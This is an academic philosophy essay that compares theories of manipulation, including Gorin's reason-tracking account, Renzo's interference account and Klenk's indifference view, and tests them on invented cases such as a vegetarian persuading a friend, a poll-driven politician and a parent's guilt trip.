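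Both the influencer's conclusion and the considerations she offers for it must vary with the reasons. Ada told Ben that all his friends agreed with her, and she did so only because she believed that factory farming was wrong. If she had thought it permissible, she wouldn't have tried to persuade him. If only the conclusion had to vary with the reasons, her lie would pass the test, and so would every lie that people tell for the sake of what they take to be the truth. Gorin can't accept this, since he criticizes Noggle for, among other things, overlooking well-meant manipulation. The consideration Ada offered didn't vary with the reasons, because she would have cited Ben's friends whatever they thought.

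Without the word "deliberately", sincere people could count as manipulators. Suppose Ada grew up among vegetarians and would have found some argument against factory farming convincing however weak the case was. Her influence on Ben then tracks reasons badly, but it would be harsh to call her a manipulator when she sincerely offers him what she thinks is a good argument. "Deliberately" has to mean something like knowingly letting something other than the reasons decide what one says, which is close to Baron's recklessness. It can't mean that manipulators *want* their influence not to track reasons, since Green would be delighted if the best arguments always polled best.

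There is still a problem with the counterfactual. Imagine an electorate that would notice every flaw in an argument. Bad arguments would poll badly, and Green would drop them. Her speeches would then track reasons, by way of the voters, although she chose them in the same spirit as before. The counterfactual therefore implies that nobody can manipulate such voters with arguments in this way. That isn't absurd, since part of the point of open debate is to make self-interested people argue well. But it doesn't fit Gorin's explanation that manipulators care about whether reasons are effective and not about whether they justify anything, because Green's attitude is the same with either electorate. If manipulation depends on that attitude, the counterfactual is useful evidence of manipulation but isn't what manipulation consists in.

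### What Green's voters can complain about

A sceptic may deny that Green manipulated anyone. According to *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that influence is not manipulative as long as it involves the person's rationality. The paper replies that Dennett overlooks the many factors that implicitly weigh on people when they decide rationally. That is a fair point about a cafeteria or a shop, but it doesn't apply to Green, because we can suppose that her voters weighed only the arguments. The sceptic might also compare her to a tutor who teaches valid proofs only because examiners reward them. The tutor may be mercenary, but a pupil who has understood a proof seems to have no complaint.

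Green's voters do have a complaint, though it may not be the one Gorin has in mind. They were choosing a person as well as a set of policies. Good arguments for the policies didn't show that she would stick to them once the polls changed, or that she wouldn't spend her time in office on something they opposed. Presumably they took her to mean what she said. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, separate manipulation from other influence by two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, and Green seems to lack the honesty. They also measure the degree of manipulation with a "hypothetical disclosure test". Judging by the name, applying it to Green would mean asking whether her campaign would have worked if voters had known how she ran it.

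Suppose Green opened every speech by saying that she chose her topics from the polls, that what she really cares about is emissions, and that her listeners should judge her arguments on their merits. This hardly seems manipulative, but her speeches would track reasons no better than before. So a good part of the reaction to Gorin's example seems to come from what Green hides. The same goes for the man who planned to lie, since anyone who learned of his plan would resent the lie he meant to tell.

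A case with no election and no need for trust would be a better test. Say an animal charity pays a campaigner for each person she converts, and has found that people like Ben respond to sound arguments. She gives him the argument about the suffering of pigs. She would have used a rumour if rumours had worked better. Ben doesn't take her word for anything. He checks the premises, finds that they are true and comes to believe that factory farming is wrong.

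If Ben later finds out how the campaigner chose the argument, he can say that she was ready to mislead him and that he was lucky to get a good one. He can also say, following Mills, that she handled him like a machine that happened to run on arguments. These are real criticisms of the campaigner and good grounds for not trusting her next time. But they give Ben no reason to reconsider what he now believes about pigs, or to wish she had said something else. People who are sure that Green is a manipulator may well be less sure about the campaigner.

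The case would be different if the campaigner had left things out. Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for something she believes but omits facts that she thinks would mislead him. Breakey argues that she is guilty of "rational manipulation." Bob might well want to decide for himself whether those facts are misleading. Bob's complaint is stronger than Ben's, but it doesn't depend on indifference to reasons. Anna omits the facts because she cares whether Bob gets the right answer.

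Other sceptics can accept that Green and the campaigner are manipulators but deny that this makes their actions wrong. Gorin doesn't think that manipulation always counts against an act. His example is a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her considered judgment but that her illness makes difficult. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. The philosopher Sophie Gibert, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. Green's voters might plausibly claim a right not to be misled about her plans, but it is harder to name a right of Ben's that the campaigner infringed.

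### Renzo on interfering with the target's response

In a 2025 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo gives an example of each in an earlier outline of the account, in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021). You might play on a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose an anti-discrimination policy, or persuade him to support it only to impress the boss.

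Knocking someone unconscious also stops him from responding to reasons, but it isn't manipulation. For Renzo, a manipulator has to work through the target's own deliberation, so that the harder she tries to do what she has reason to do, the further she goes wrong. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. She reasonably concludes that she must kill Clint. In a variant, Al has investigated carefully, believes there is a bomb, and persuades Bianca in good faith. She reasons equally well in both versions and reaches the same mistaken conclusion. Al manipulates her only when he intends her apparent reasons to differ from her real ones.

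Renzo focuses on action, but he notes that one can also manipulate people into mistaken beliefs or uncalled-for emotions. If we extend his two ways of falling short to moral beliefs, they handle Ada's lie about Ben's friends well. If factory farming is wrong, she has led Ben to a true belief for a bad reason, and if it is permissible, she has led him to a false one. Ben falls short either way, so we needn't first settle whether factory farming is wrong. The account is less helpful with Ada's remark over the pork chop. If she sincerely thinks that Ben ought to feel guilty, then on this account, as on Noggle's, she doesn't seem to be manipulating him.

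Renzo and Gorin disagree about the campaigner. She chose her argument because it would work and would have chosen a rumour just as readily. On Gorin's account she manipulates Ben, because her influence deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo's account implies that she doesn't, because Ben believes what he has reason to believe, for the right reasons, and she did nothing to hinder him. Her plan even depended on his responding well. Renzo's account therefore fits the thought that Ben has little to complain about, while Gorin's reflects what is wrong with her attitude.

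Renzo's account handles her case less well if she turns to rumours. Suppose the charity's research changes, and she tells Ben something shocking about a local farm without checking whether it is true. If she knew it was false, Renzo could say she intended to mislead Ben, since misleading him would be her way of converting him. But she doesn't know. She wants Ben to reach a certain conclusion and has no intention, good or bad, about how well he reasons. It would be odd if that protected her from the charge of manipulation. Baron's talk of recklessness fits her case better, as does the view of Klenk, who develops Gorin's idea by asking whether an influencer chose her method in order to reveal reasons.

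## Klenk on indifference to whether a method reveals reasons

Baron's reckless manipulator and Gorin's manipulator, whose influence deliberately fails to track reasons, both disregard something that ought to have guided them. Klenk tries to say exactly what manipulators disregard. *(Online) manipulation* defines manipulative action as follows: someone aims to manipulate a target if and only if (a) she aims for the target to do, think or feel something through some method, and (b) she disregards whether this method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

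Ada's lie about Ben's friends meets both parts. She wants him to think factory farming is wrong, and she believes the suffering of pigs is an excellent reason to think so. But the lie does nothing to show him that reason, and this made no difference to her when she chose to lie.

### What a manipulator disregards

Part (a) excludes accidents. If Ben happens to overhear Ada crying about the pigs and it changes his mind, she hasn't manipulated him. Since the response can be a thought or a feeling, the definition covers moral attitudes, whereas Sunstein's covers only choices. Almost anything can be a method. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, the 2020 chapter where he first set out the account, Klenk counts gestures as methods, and even not answering when someone calls, since silence can provoke people too.

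Neither part requires the method to work. Klenk accepts that there can be "very bad manipulators", so the car salesman acts manipulatively even if his customer sees through him. Whether the customer's behaviour counts as manipulated is a separate question, and Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that an injustice has to explain the behaviour in the right way.

The method doesn't have to be hidden either. Klenk borrows a wartime example from the philosophers Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. They knew these soldiers wouldn't believe the promise, but hoped white soldiers would start to wonder who else believed it. The resulting distrust led the Americans to withdraw the African American units. The propagandists plainly didn't choose the promise to show anyone a reason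 for distrust.

Klenk uses "eventually existing reasons" in part (b) to mean reasons that may or may not exist, not reasons that will exist one day. In one of his examples, an advertising manager makes video clips about a detergent's superior cleaning power, with no evidence that it cleans better. She probably has no reasons to reveal, but a school board that rearranges a cafeteria so that pupils eat more healthily does. Klenk counts both as manipulative because neither chose the method in order to reveal reasons.

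So a manipulator can care a lot about whether the target has reasons. Parents who trick a child into going to bed usually know that the child needs sleep, and that may be why they do it. But they don't care whether the trick reveals this to the child, perhaps because the child is too young to understand. Klenk differs here from Noggle and Renzo, whose accounts seem to imply that an influencer who sincerely thinks the target's response is appropriate isn't manipulating. Mike may be convinced that Janice has good reason to stay at home. On Klenk's account, he still manipulated her if he would have made her feel guilty whether or not it helped her see that reason.

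*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case of this kind, in which Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. There is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart trusts the wrong people and can't take it in, so Kelly appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Klenk says he is unsure whether this is manipulation. His definition implies that it is, since Kelly would have made this appeal whether or not it showed Bart anything about Biden. Perhaps Klenk hesitates because Kelly had no better method available, but that seems relevant to whether we should blame Kelly, not to whether Kelly manipulated Bart.

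One might instead say that manipulators don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target, which Klenk takes to be close to Gorin's view. Klenk thinks this would make manipulation too hard to avoid, since a marketer whose poster sets out the actual benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the ends of everyone who walks past. That seems right, but the marketer avoids manipulation only if he wanted a poster that informs people. If he would have been just as willing to print invented benefits, he is no better than the campaigner whom the animal charity pays for each convert.

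Another of Klenk's examples fits the definition badly. Little Daniel doesn't want to go to bed, and his mother promises him chocolate the next day if he goes now. Klenk says she acts manipulatively. But the chocolate is a reason to go to bed, and she promises it because Daniel will see it as one. To get Klenk's verdict, we have to restrict part (b) to reasons that exist independently of the method, such as Daniel's need for sleep. Threats then look manipulative too, because a robber also creates the reason his victim acts on. In *(Online) manipulation* Klenk accepts that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, with force and reduced agency added. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he keeps the two apart, arguing that a coercer depends on the victim having a good reason to comply.

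### The test and the meditation app

Klenk imagines the manipulator thinking roughly "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons", where m is the method. The thought needn't be conscious. It suggests a simple test. The influencer is manipulating if she would still have chosen the method had it revealed no reasons.

Klenk reverses the answers when he applies this test to the meditation app Headspace. He asks whether the designers would have chosen the app's "Mindful Moments" notifications if these had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He writes that the notifications are manipulative if the answer is "no", for instance because the designers introduced them to maximise engagement. But designers who only want engagement would have chosen the notifications anyway, so for them the answer is "yes". The answer is "no" for designers who would have rejected notifications that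 gave users no reason to be mindful.

The engagement example makes clear which designers Klenk has in mind, so this is a slip and not a different theory. The sentence is the same in Klenk's manuscript and in the published article. It may go back to the 2020 chapter, where Klenk instead asks whether a system can pursue maximum engagement while intending to reveal the user's reasons, and where the answer "no" does indicate manipulation.

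### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk has changed the name of his account twice. He first called it "carelessness", and explained in the 2020 chapter that this "does not denote sloppiness, negligence, or failure" but an utter disregard for even trying to reveal reasons. He compared it to being carefree about what other people think of you, since you can be carefree in that way and still happen to have an excellent reputation. He then switched to "negligence", one of the words he had ruled out. *Interpersonal Manipulation* and the 2022 chapter both describe manipulation as negligence, and Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation* quotes him defining it for general readers as "negligent influence".

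"Negligence" seems the worst of the three words, because people can be negligent without being indifferent. A doctor may care very much about her patients and still negligently forget to check a dose. Using the word could lead us to blame influencers who try to reveal reasons but do it badly.

Klenk later settled on "indifference", but for a different reason. He writes in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of "careless, lazy folks", while many manipulators are clever schemers. One of his examples is Shakespeare's Iago, who convinces Othello that his wife has been unfaithful. Iago plans in great detail, but he cares about Othello's reasons only so far as they make Othello do what Iago wants.

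"Indifference" isn't quite the right word either. An activist might want Ben to give up meat out of shame, because ashamed people are easier to recruit, and so make sure that he doesn't start thinking about the pigs. She wants her method not to reveal the reasons for giving up meat, so she isn't indifferent to whether it does. Taken literally, part (b) doesn't cover her, because she doesn't disregard whether her method reveals those reasons.

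Klenk's more recent wording, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), fits the activist's case better. It describes a manipulative influence as one that is meant to work but "is not explained by the aim to reveal reasons". The activist doesn't aim to reveal reasons, so that aim can't explain her choice, and on this account she manipulates Ben.

This wording also makes it easier to recognise manipulation that nobody quite intended. In an example Klenk takes from the designer Harry Brignull, a website owner uses software that tests versions of a page on visitors and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The winning page may contain a trick, such as a subscription that is very hard to cancel. The owner never meant to trick anyone and may not have looked at the page. But the software kept the page because it sells, not because anyone wanted visitors to see whether they had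 reason to buy. Klenk concludes that the owner may be acting manipulatively, though Noggle's account would miss it.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk also argues that hardly any fraudsters deceive people for the sake of it. Someone who sends a parent a fake message from a child in distress wants money, and he deceives the parent because that works. So we learn more from asking why he chose the message than from asking whether he had a special intention to mislead. Klenk applies the same question to machines by looking at a method's function. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which we can't identify in many cases of algorithmic curation.

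The aim of revealing reasons can partly explain even a manipulator's choice of method, though. The charity's campaigner, for example, meant to convert Ben by showing him reasons. Klenk answers that a manipulator never pursues the revealing of reasons "as a final end", but does it while it works and stops when something else works better.

Requiring ordinary persuaders to have revealing reasons as a "final end" may be too demanding. An honest salesman wants his commission and has no independent desire to enlighten people about cars, but he wants to sell only to customers who understand what they are buying. For him, revealing reasons is more like a condition on how he pursues his end. Klenk seems to allow this, since he says we can want people to do something just because it is good for us, so long as we want them to do it because they see their own reasons for it.

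### Two counterfactual conditions

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also states the account as a pair of conditionals, which Klenk calls Negligence I and Negligence II:

- **Negligence I:** Had the method not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- **Negligence II:** Had the influencer chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

Despite their names, these are meant to be true of people who persuade properly. Someone manipulates if she violates either of them. (Klenk later writes as if she had to violate both, but the definition itself has "or".)

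Ada's argument about the pigs satisfies both conditions, as long as it is sound and Ben can follow it. It shows him reasons, and she would have looked for another method if it hadn't. Her lie violates both, because it shows him nothing about the pigs and she chose it anyway.

Klenk adds Negligence II to handle the case of Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*. Suppose you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, and that these necessarily reveal reasons to him. There is then no possible situation in which your proof fails to reveal reasons, so you can't violate Negligence I. Klenk thinks you could still manipulate Spock, because people can use good reasoning manipulatively, as Gorin's politician does. But Negligence II doesn't solve this problem, because any proof you send Spock reveals reasons to him, so you satisfy that condition as well.

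Negligence II doesn't help because it doesn't depend on the influencer's motives. Since the influencer did choose the method, the condition depends only on whether the method in fact revealed reasons. A sincere person who explains things badly can therefore count as a manipulator. Suppose Ada very much wants Ben to understand what is wrong with factory farming, but gets so tangled up in studies of pig cognition that he can't follow her, and he agrees only because she is so upset. Her explanation revealed no reasons to him, so she violates Negligence II.

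That can't be right, and it conflicts with what Klenk says elsewhere. According to the 2020 chapter, an influencer persuades if she *intends* the target to become aware of the reasons, whether or not he does. Part (b) of the later definition doesn't apply to Ada either, since she didn't disregard whether Ben would see the reasons. Negligence II could also make Ada a manipulator for an honest mistake, because if factory farming is permissible, even a perfectly clear argument against it may have no reasons to reveal. The account would then no longer be content-neutral.

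Dropping Negligence II wouldn't be enough to clear her. She also violates Negligence I, taken literally, because she chose a method that didn't reveal reasons. Anyone who violates Negligence II by using a method also violates Negligence I, so including Negligence II never adds to the list of violators.

Negligence I is also too lenient. The campaigner knows that Ben checks arguments. If her argument had revealed no reasons, it wouldn't have convinced him, and she would have used something else. She therefore satisfies the condition although she cares only about conversions. Gorin's counterfactual has the same problem when voters notice every flaw.

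We can avoid both problems by asking whether the influencer would still have chosen her method if she had believed it would work just as well without revealing any reasons. The muddled Ada wouldn't have, because she wanted Ben to understand. The campaigner would have, and so would someone who sends Spock proofs only to get his own way. This question replaces both of Klenk's conditions and is closer than either to the thought he attributes to the manipulator.

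| Case | Negligence I | Negligence II | Manipulation on Klenk's two conditions? | Manipulation on the revised question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's clear, sound argument | True | True | No | No |
| Ada's lie about Ben's friends | False | False | Yes | Yes |
| Ada's sincere but muddled argument | False | False | Yes | No |
| The campaigner's sound argument | True | True | No | Yes |
| A schemer's proof for Spock | True | True | No | Yes |

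A clumsy explanation can also be manipulative. Suppose several people have told Ada that nobody can follow her explanation, but she keeps giving it because her distress persuades people. She may use the same words as before, but she no longer cares whether they reveal reasons.

The revised question can still give the wrong answer. Ada might give Ben a clear argument because she wants him to understand, even though she would have settled for an empty slogan if she had thought it would work as well. What she would have done doesn't change why she acted as she did. Klenk hopes that causal models will one day help to identify manipulation, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he presents counterfactual comparison only as an initial idea about how to apply his account, and that caution seems right.

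### Bullshit and feeling

Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, whereas liars pay attention to the truth, if only to say something else. What bullshitters say may be true, just as manipulators sometimes give people excellent reasons. Klenk's notion of manipulation is wider than bullshit because it isn't limited to speech. In an example he takes from Barnhill, you bake cookies before showing your house to buyers because the smell will make them keener to buy. The smell is neither true nor false, but you didn't choose it to show them a reason for buying the house.

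The comparison with bullshit may mislead us about lies, which are usually manipulation in Klenk's sense but are not bullshit in Frankfurt's. When Ada lies about what Ben's friends think, she cares what they really think, because she means to say something different. But she is indifferent to whether her words reveal the reasons against factory farming.

Klenk is also unsure how far the parallel extends to context. The philosopher Don Fallis holds that people can deceive or bullshit only where others expect truthful assertion. Klenk doubts that manipulation needs a similar setting. Lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other even where nobody expects them to give reasons. In his view, context matters to how we judge manipulation but not to whether something counts as manipulation.

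For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it helps the target to do, think or feel what reasons support, and to do so because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures, insinuations, displays of emotion and testimony, as when someone tells a smoker that the experts agree that smoking causes cancer. Persuading someone without an argument therefore need not be manipulative. By "helps" Klenk means roughly "makes more likely". This is rather loose, since a strong coffee might make Ben more responsive to reasons without revealing any, and Klenk says that the notion needs more work.

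Ada's film could well reveal reasons. Ben may have known for years that pigs on factory farms suffer without seeing why it matters, and watching one struggle in a crate may make him see it. If Ada shows him the film for that purpose, she isn't manipulating him, however upset he gets, but she is manipulating him if she shows it because she has noticed that people in tears tend to agree to whatever they're asked.

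The same is true of her remark over the pork chop. Guilt might make Ben see that he is paying for something he deplores, or it might just make him order the soup. Whether she manipulates him depends on which of these effects led her to say it. Klenk notes in the 2024 paper that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a manipulative guilt trip or a harmless conversation, so we can't tell which from the words alone.

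### When manipulation is wrong

For Klenk, an action either is or isn't manipulative. Mixed motives, which are common, complicate this. Ada may show the film partly to make Ben see something and partly because it makes people cry. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice of method. That gives a cut-off, but someone for whom revealing reasons was barely decisive differs little from someone for whom it was almost decisive. The cut-off matters less if, as Klenk thinks, the wrongness of manipulation comes in degrees.

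It also matters less because Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He needs to allow for manipulation that isn't wrong, because his definition covers so much. Sellers, people who flirt and tired parents seldom choose their methods to reveal reasons to the people they influence. Klenk accepts that a great many economic interactions are manipulative on his account, and replies that not everything manipulative is objectionable. A good purpose also doesn't stop an influence from being manipulative. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) writes that paternalistic influence, which seeks good ends such as better health or learning, "may still end up using manipulative means".

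Klenk thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates norms which, in some contexts, favour persuasion. Lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, and parents may often manipulate small children, but this becomes less acceptable as the children get better at responding to reasons. By itself, this is little more than the claim that manipulation is wrong where there is a norm against it. Klenk gives it more content by appealing to respect for agency. Manipulators treat people as objects that sometimes happen to respond to reasons, and presumably this is more disrespectful the more capable people are of using reasons themselves. Ben is an adult trying to settle a moral question, so Ada owes him more than Daniel's mother owes Daniel at bedtime.

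Klenk explains the connection with autonomy in a similar way. If the influencer treats revealing reasons as an afterthought, the target has less opportunity to understand his situation and decide accordingly. But Klenk doesn't think manipulation has to reduce anyone's control over their own life.

Klenk is less consistent about whether permissible manipulation leaves anything to regret. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that lovers may manipulate each other "without moral residue". A footnote in the 2020 chapter finds "a slight blemish" even in everyday cases, because persuasion would have been preferable if it had worked equally well. The 2022 chapter calls manipulative behaviour an injustice, though sometimes a trivial one that is permissible overall.

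Any of these views is compatible with a definition that leaves wrongness out. Klenk could define manipulation as indifference and then argue separately that such indifference always wrongs people a little. But he can't also say that lovers manipulate each other without wronging each other even slightly. The view in *Interpersonal Manipulation* seems the most plausible, because it is hard to see how flirting wrongs a willing partner, or how promising Daniel chocolate wrongs him.

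## Hard cases for the indifference view

Klenk's account is too broad if people can be indifferent to revealing reasons without manipulating anyone, and too narrow if they can manipulate someone while caring a great deal about revealing reasons to him.

### Bakers, jokes and job interviews

A baker props his door open because the smell of bread brings people in. Fresh bread is a good reason to visit a bakery, and passers-by can tell from the smell that there is some. But the baker has never thought about that, and he would have used an artificial scent if it had been cheaper. On Klenk's account he is manipulating passers-by, though hardly anyone would call him manipulative. The account gives the same verdict on the marketers in one of Klenk's examples, and there many people would agree. Those marketers show a woman more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches,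 until she starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

People who dress up for a job interview want to make a good impression, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, what someone wears on one day is poor evidence of what he is usually like. Cohen says that we would normally call this "dressing appropriately", and that it could even be disrespectful to turn up in whatever one felt like wearing. On Klenk's account, whether it is manipulation depends on what the candidate was thinking when he chose his suit, which few candidates could say. He is manipulating the interviewers if he chose it simply because suits impress people, but not if he chose it to show that he takes the job seriously, or wore it because everyone does and had no thought of influencing them.

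Cheering up a friend is a worse problem for the indifference view. Suppose Ben has lost his job, and Ada tells him a joke about a parrot to make him feel better, without caring whether it shows him any reason to. If she had patted him on the shoulder, as in an example of Cohen's, Klenk could perhaps say that she was showing Ben that he had a friend, which is a reason to feel better. The joke shows him no such reason. Klenk also can't answer that the joke gives Ben a reason to laugh, because he has to exclude reasons that the method itself creates. Otherwise promising Daniel chocolate wouldn't be manipulative. Sunstein doesn't have this problem, since his definition covers only choices.

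Small children are an easier case for Klenk. Cohen imagines a little girl who won't change out of her pyjamas. You tell her that if she can dress faster than you, she is now "truly a grown up". Most parents would admit this is manipulation, and few would feel guilty about it.

Klenk thinks that in the other cases too, sellers, friends and interview candidates may all be manipulating people, perhaps without doing anything wrong. Others have reached similar conclusions by different routes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cohen thinks that quelling someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly is manipulation, and that human relations depend on such things. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that falling in love often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it.

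This reply is consistent, but "manipulation" then loses most of its use as a criticism. On Klenk's account, saying that social media platforms manipulate their users is still informative, but it no longer explains what is wrong with the platforms, since they might only be doing what the baker does. A critic also has to explain why users could expect the platforms to show them reasons.

A definition this broad also makes it hard to keep even a presumption against manipulation. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, distinguishes two ways of defeating such a presumption. If you freely agree to let someone persuade you by any means he likes, your consent can remove the wrong altogether. If someone has excellent reasons for lying to you, he may be right to do it, but he may still owe you an apology. Neither applies to the joke, because Ada did nothing wrong that would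 require Ben's consent or an excuse.

Klenk stretches "manipulation" further when he allows that it may include coercion. The word then covers nearly everything except persuasion and becomes less useful for deciding whom to blame. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, points out that people who act under coercion are usually not to blame, whereas an adulterer can't escape blame by showing that someone openly seduced him. If manipulation includes coercion, we can't tell whether someone is still responsible just from knowing that he was manipulated.

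Klenk could make the weaker claim that indifference is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. But even this would be false if some manipulators are not indifferent.

### The sincere father and the zealot

Klenk says his account correctly classifies Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, but Barnhill's story doesn't settle whether it does. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty about frightening her parents, and he tells her about their fear, which is at least something for her to consider. If he spoke as he did because he wanted her to see how her trip would affect them, he wasn't indifferent, and on Klenk's account he didn't manipulate her.

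A defender of the account can point out that Mike went on about it for a whole weekend. Janice knew about her parents' fear after he had mentioned it once, so a wish to inform her doesn't explain the tenth time. Mike might answer that she knew it without taking it in, just as Ben knew about the pigs before he saw the film. But suppose Janice had said that she fully understood how frightened they would be, and that she was still going. A father who wanted her to see a reason would have been disappointed, but he would have had little more to say. If Mike would have carried on anyway, he wanted something other than for her to see the reason.

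Mike may also be wrong about his own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but that is plausibly what the presents are for. Klenk likewise says that the manipulator's thought needn't be conscious. So Mike can honestly believe that he is only pointing out a reason and still be using whatever keeps Janice at home. But one can always suspect a hidden motive, and if Klenk's defenders do so whenever someone seems to be a sincere manipulator, no example could count against the account.

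Some sincere people will pass every reasonable test, though. One example is a zealot who shows people the most distressing pictures of factory farms he can find, because he thinks horror is the right response and nobody can see what is wrong without it. Some zealots are plainly indifferent, since they would use a picture they knew was staged if it horrified people just as much, or would be content if Ben promised to agree to anything so long as the pictures stopped. This zealot would be dismayed by both. He has never asked whether his pictures show Ben a reason, because it seems obvious to him that they do. He can take this for granted and still care about it.

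On Klenk's account, this man isn't a manipulator, even if his pictures aren't typical and Ben is too shaken to think. Neither is an equally sincere zealot with a terrible cause, as Noggle accepted for the sincere racist. Sunstein could still call the man a manipulator, because Ben has had little chance to reflect.

Gorin could disagree too. Cohen quotes a longer definition of Gorin's, on which an influencer who deliberately and non-coercively influences someone is manipulating him if any one of four things is true:

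1. She believes that he lacks sufficient reason for the response she wants.
2. She believes that he has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates her.
3. It does motivate her, but she deliberately leads him to the response by way of some other reason.
4. She exploits means of influence that do not reliably track reasons.

Distressing pictures arguably meet the fourth condition, since a picture of life-saving surgery can be as horrifying as a picture of cruelty. But a friendly pat on the shoulder also meets it, so Cohen thinks the condition is too broad. If Klenk added a similar condition to cover the zealot, his account would cover even more innocent behaviour than it already does.

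It seems better to accept that the zealot isn't a manipulator. Ben can still complain that the zealot was careless about which pictures were typical and overbearing in how he showed them. "Negligence", the word Klenk gave up, would suit the zealot. But Ben can't complain that the zealot didn't care whether Ben saw anything, which is much of what people resent when they find out that someone has manipulated them.

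### Leaving out the truth

Selective honesty is a harder test, because the persuader does something underhand for the sake of what she believes is the right answer. In Breakey's (2023) *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discusses abortion with Bob. She leaves out facts about fetal development because she fears they would mislead him.

Breakey gives five conditions for rational manipulation. The persuader wants to convince someone of a thesis. She thinks the thesis is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds this information because she fears it will mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. The last condition exempts politicians and salespeople, whom everyone expects to argue for one side. Anna would also have an excuse if she had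 only a few minutes and more important things to say, but not if the conversation lasted all evening.

Process accounts differ on whether Anna manipulates Bob. On the hidden-influence view she does, because he doesn't know that she is filtering what he hears. On Sunstein's 2015 definition she probably doesn't, because she gives him plenty to reflect on. Sunstein's later wording supports calling her a manipulator more strongly, since she hardly respects Bob's capacity for reflection if she won't trust him with the facts. For Noggle and Renzo she isn't a manipulator, because she is trying to help Bob respond well to his reasons.

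She probably escapes Gorin's definition too. She believes that Bob has good reason to agree with her, that belief motivates her, and she gives him that reason. If she had thought the facts about fetal development were important, she would have mentioned them. One could still object that leaving out awkward facts is an unreliable way to track reasons. Breakey observes that people tend to overrate their own rationality, so they will often be wrong about which facts are misleading.

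On Klenk's account, whether Anna is manipulating Bob depends on why she keeps quiet about the facts. She may want Bob to see why her position is right, and fear that the facts will distract him. Then she keeps quiet in order to reveal reasons, and she isn't manipulating him. Or she may simply want him to agree, and would keep quiet even if a frank discussion of the facts would help him to understand. Breakey's five conditions fit both versions. But Breakey comes closer to Klenk than one might expect, saying that the charge of manipulation looks misplaced if Anna only wants a good discussion without red herrings, and isn't "curating Bob's informational environment so she can win".

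Breakey and Klenk still disagree about the case where Anna wants Bob to agree with her *because* he understands. Breakey thinks she wrongs him anyway, since he never consented to her filtering the evidence and is entitled to make up his own mind about it. He adds that Bob's new belief is fragile, because Bob may abandon it once he finds the facts elsewhere. Klenk could use this point. If Bob can't say why the facts don't refute Anna's position, he hasn't fully seen the case for it. If Anna really wanted him to see it, she would normally bring up the facts and answer them.

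The example also shows a gap in the wording of Klenk's definition, which mentions only reasons *for* the response the influencer wants. A car salesman who carefully explains a car's real advantages but conceals its faulty brakes has shown his customer reasons for buying it. He still counts as manipulative under Klenk's explanation of what it means to reveal reasons, because hiding the brakes doesn't help the customer do what reasons support. But that explanation doesn't resolve the case of Anna, who believes the facts she left out are not reasons against her position.

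Breakey discusses a larger-scale case from the philosopher Stephen John, who argues that most people have a false picture of how science works. When they learn that scientists normally leave out some data, they start to doubt global warming, so John thinks scientists have an ethical reason to hide such practices. On Klenk's account, whether this would be manipulative depends on whether scientists wanted the public to see why experts deserve trust or just to accept what they say. Hiding how scientists work seems unlikely to help the public see why they deserve trust.

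### When a method has two attractions

Ada may have chosen her film both because it would show Ben how the pigs live and because it would make him cry. Under Klenk's test, she manipulates Ben unless revealing reasons was decisive in her choice, but "decisive" could mean either sufficient or necessary. If either motive would have been enough by itself, revealing reasons was sufficient but not necessary, since she would also have shown a film that only made him cry. If showing a film was a lot of trouble and she bothered only because it would do both, revealing reasons was necessary but not sufficient. So she manipulates Ben only in the second case if "decisive" means sufficient, and only in the first if it means necessary.

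Klenk attributes to manipulators the thought that they would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons. This suggests that "decisive" means necessary. But neither version of Ada is an obvious manipulator. To avoid manipulating Ben, it might be enough that her wish to reveal reasons was either necessary or sufficient for her choice, provided that she didn't care about revealing them merely because it works. She would then be manipulating him only if his seeing the reasons was a bonus that made no difference to her choice.

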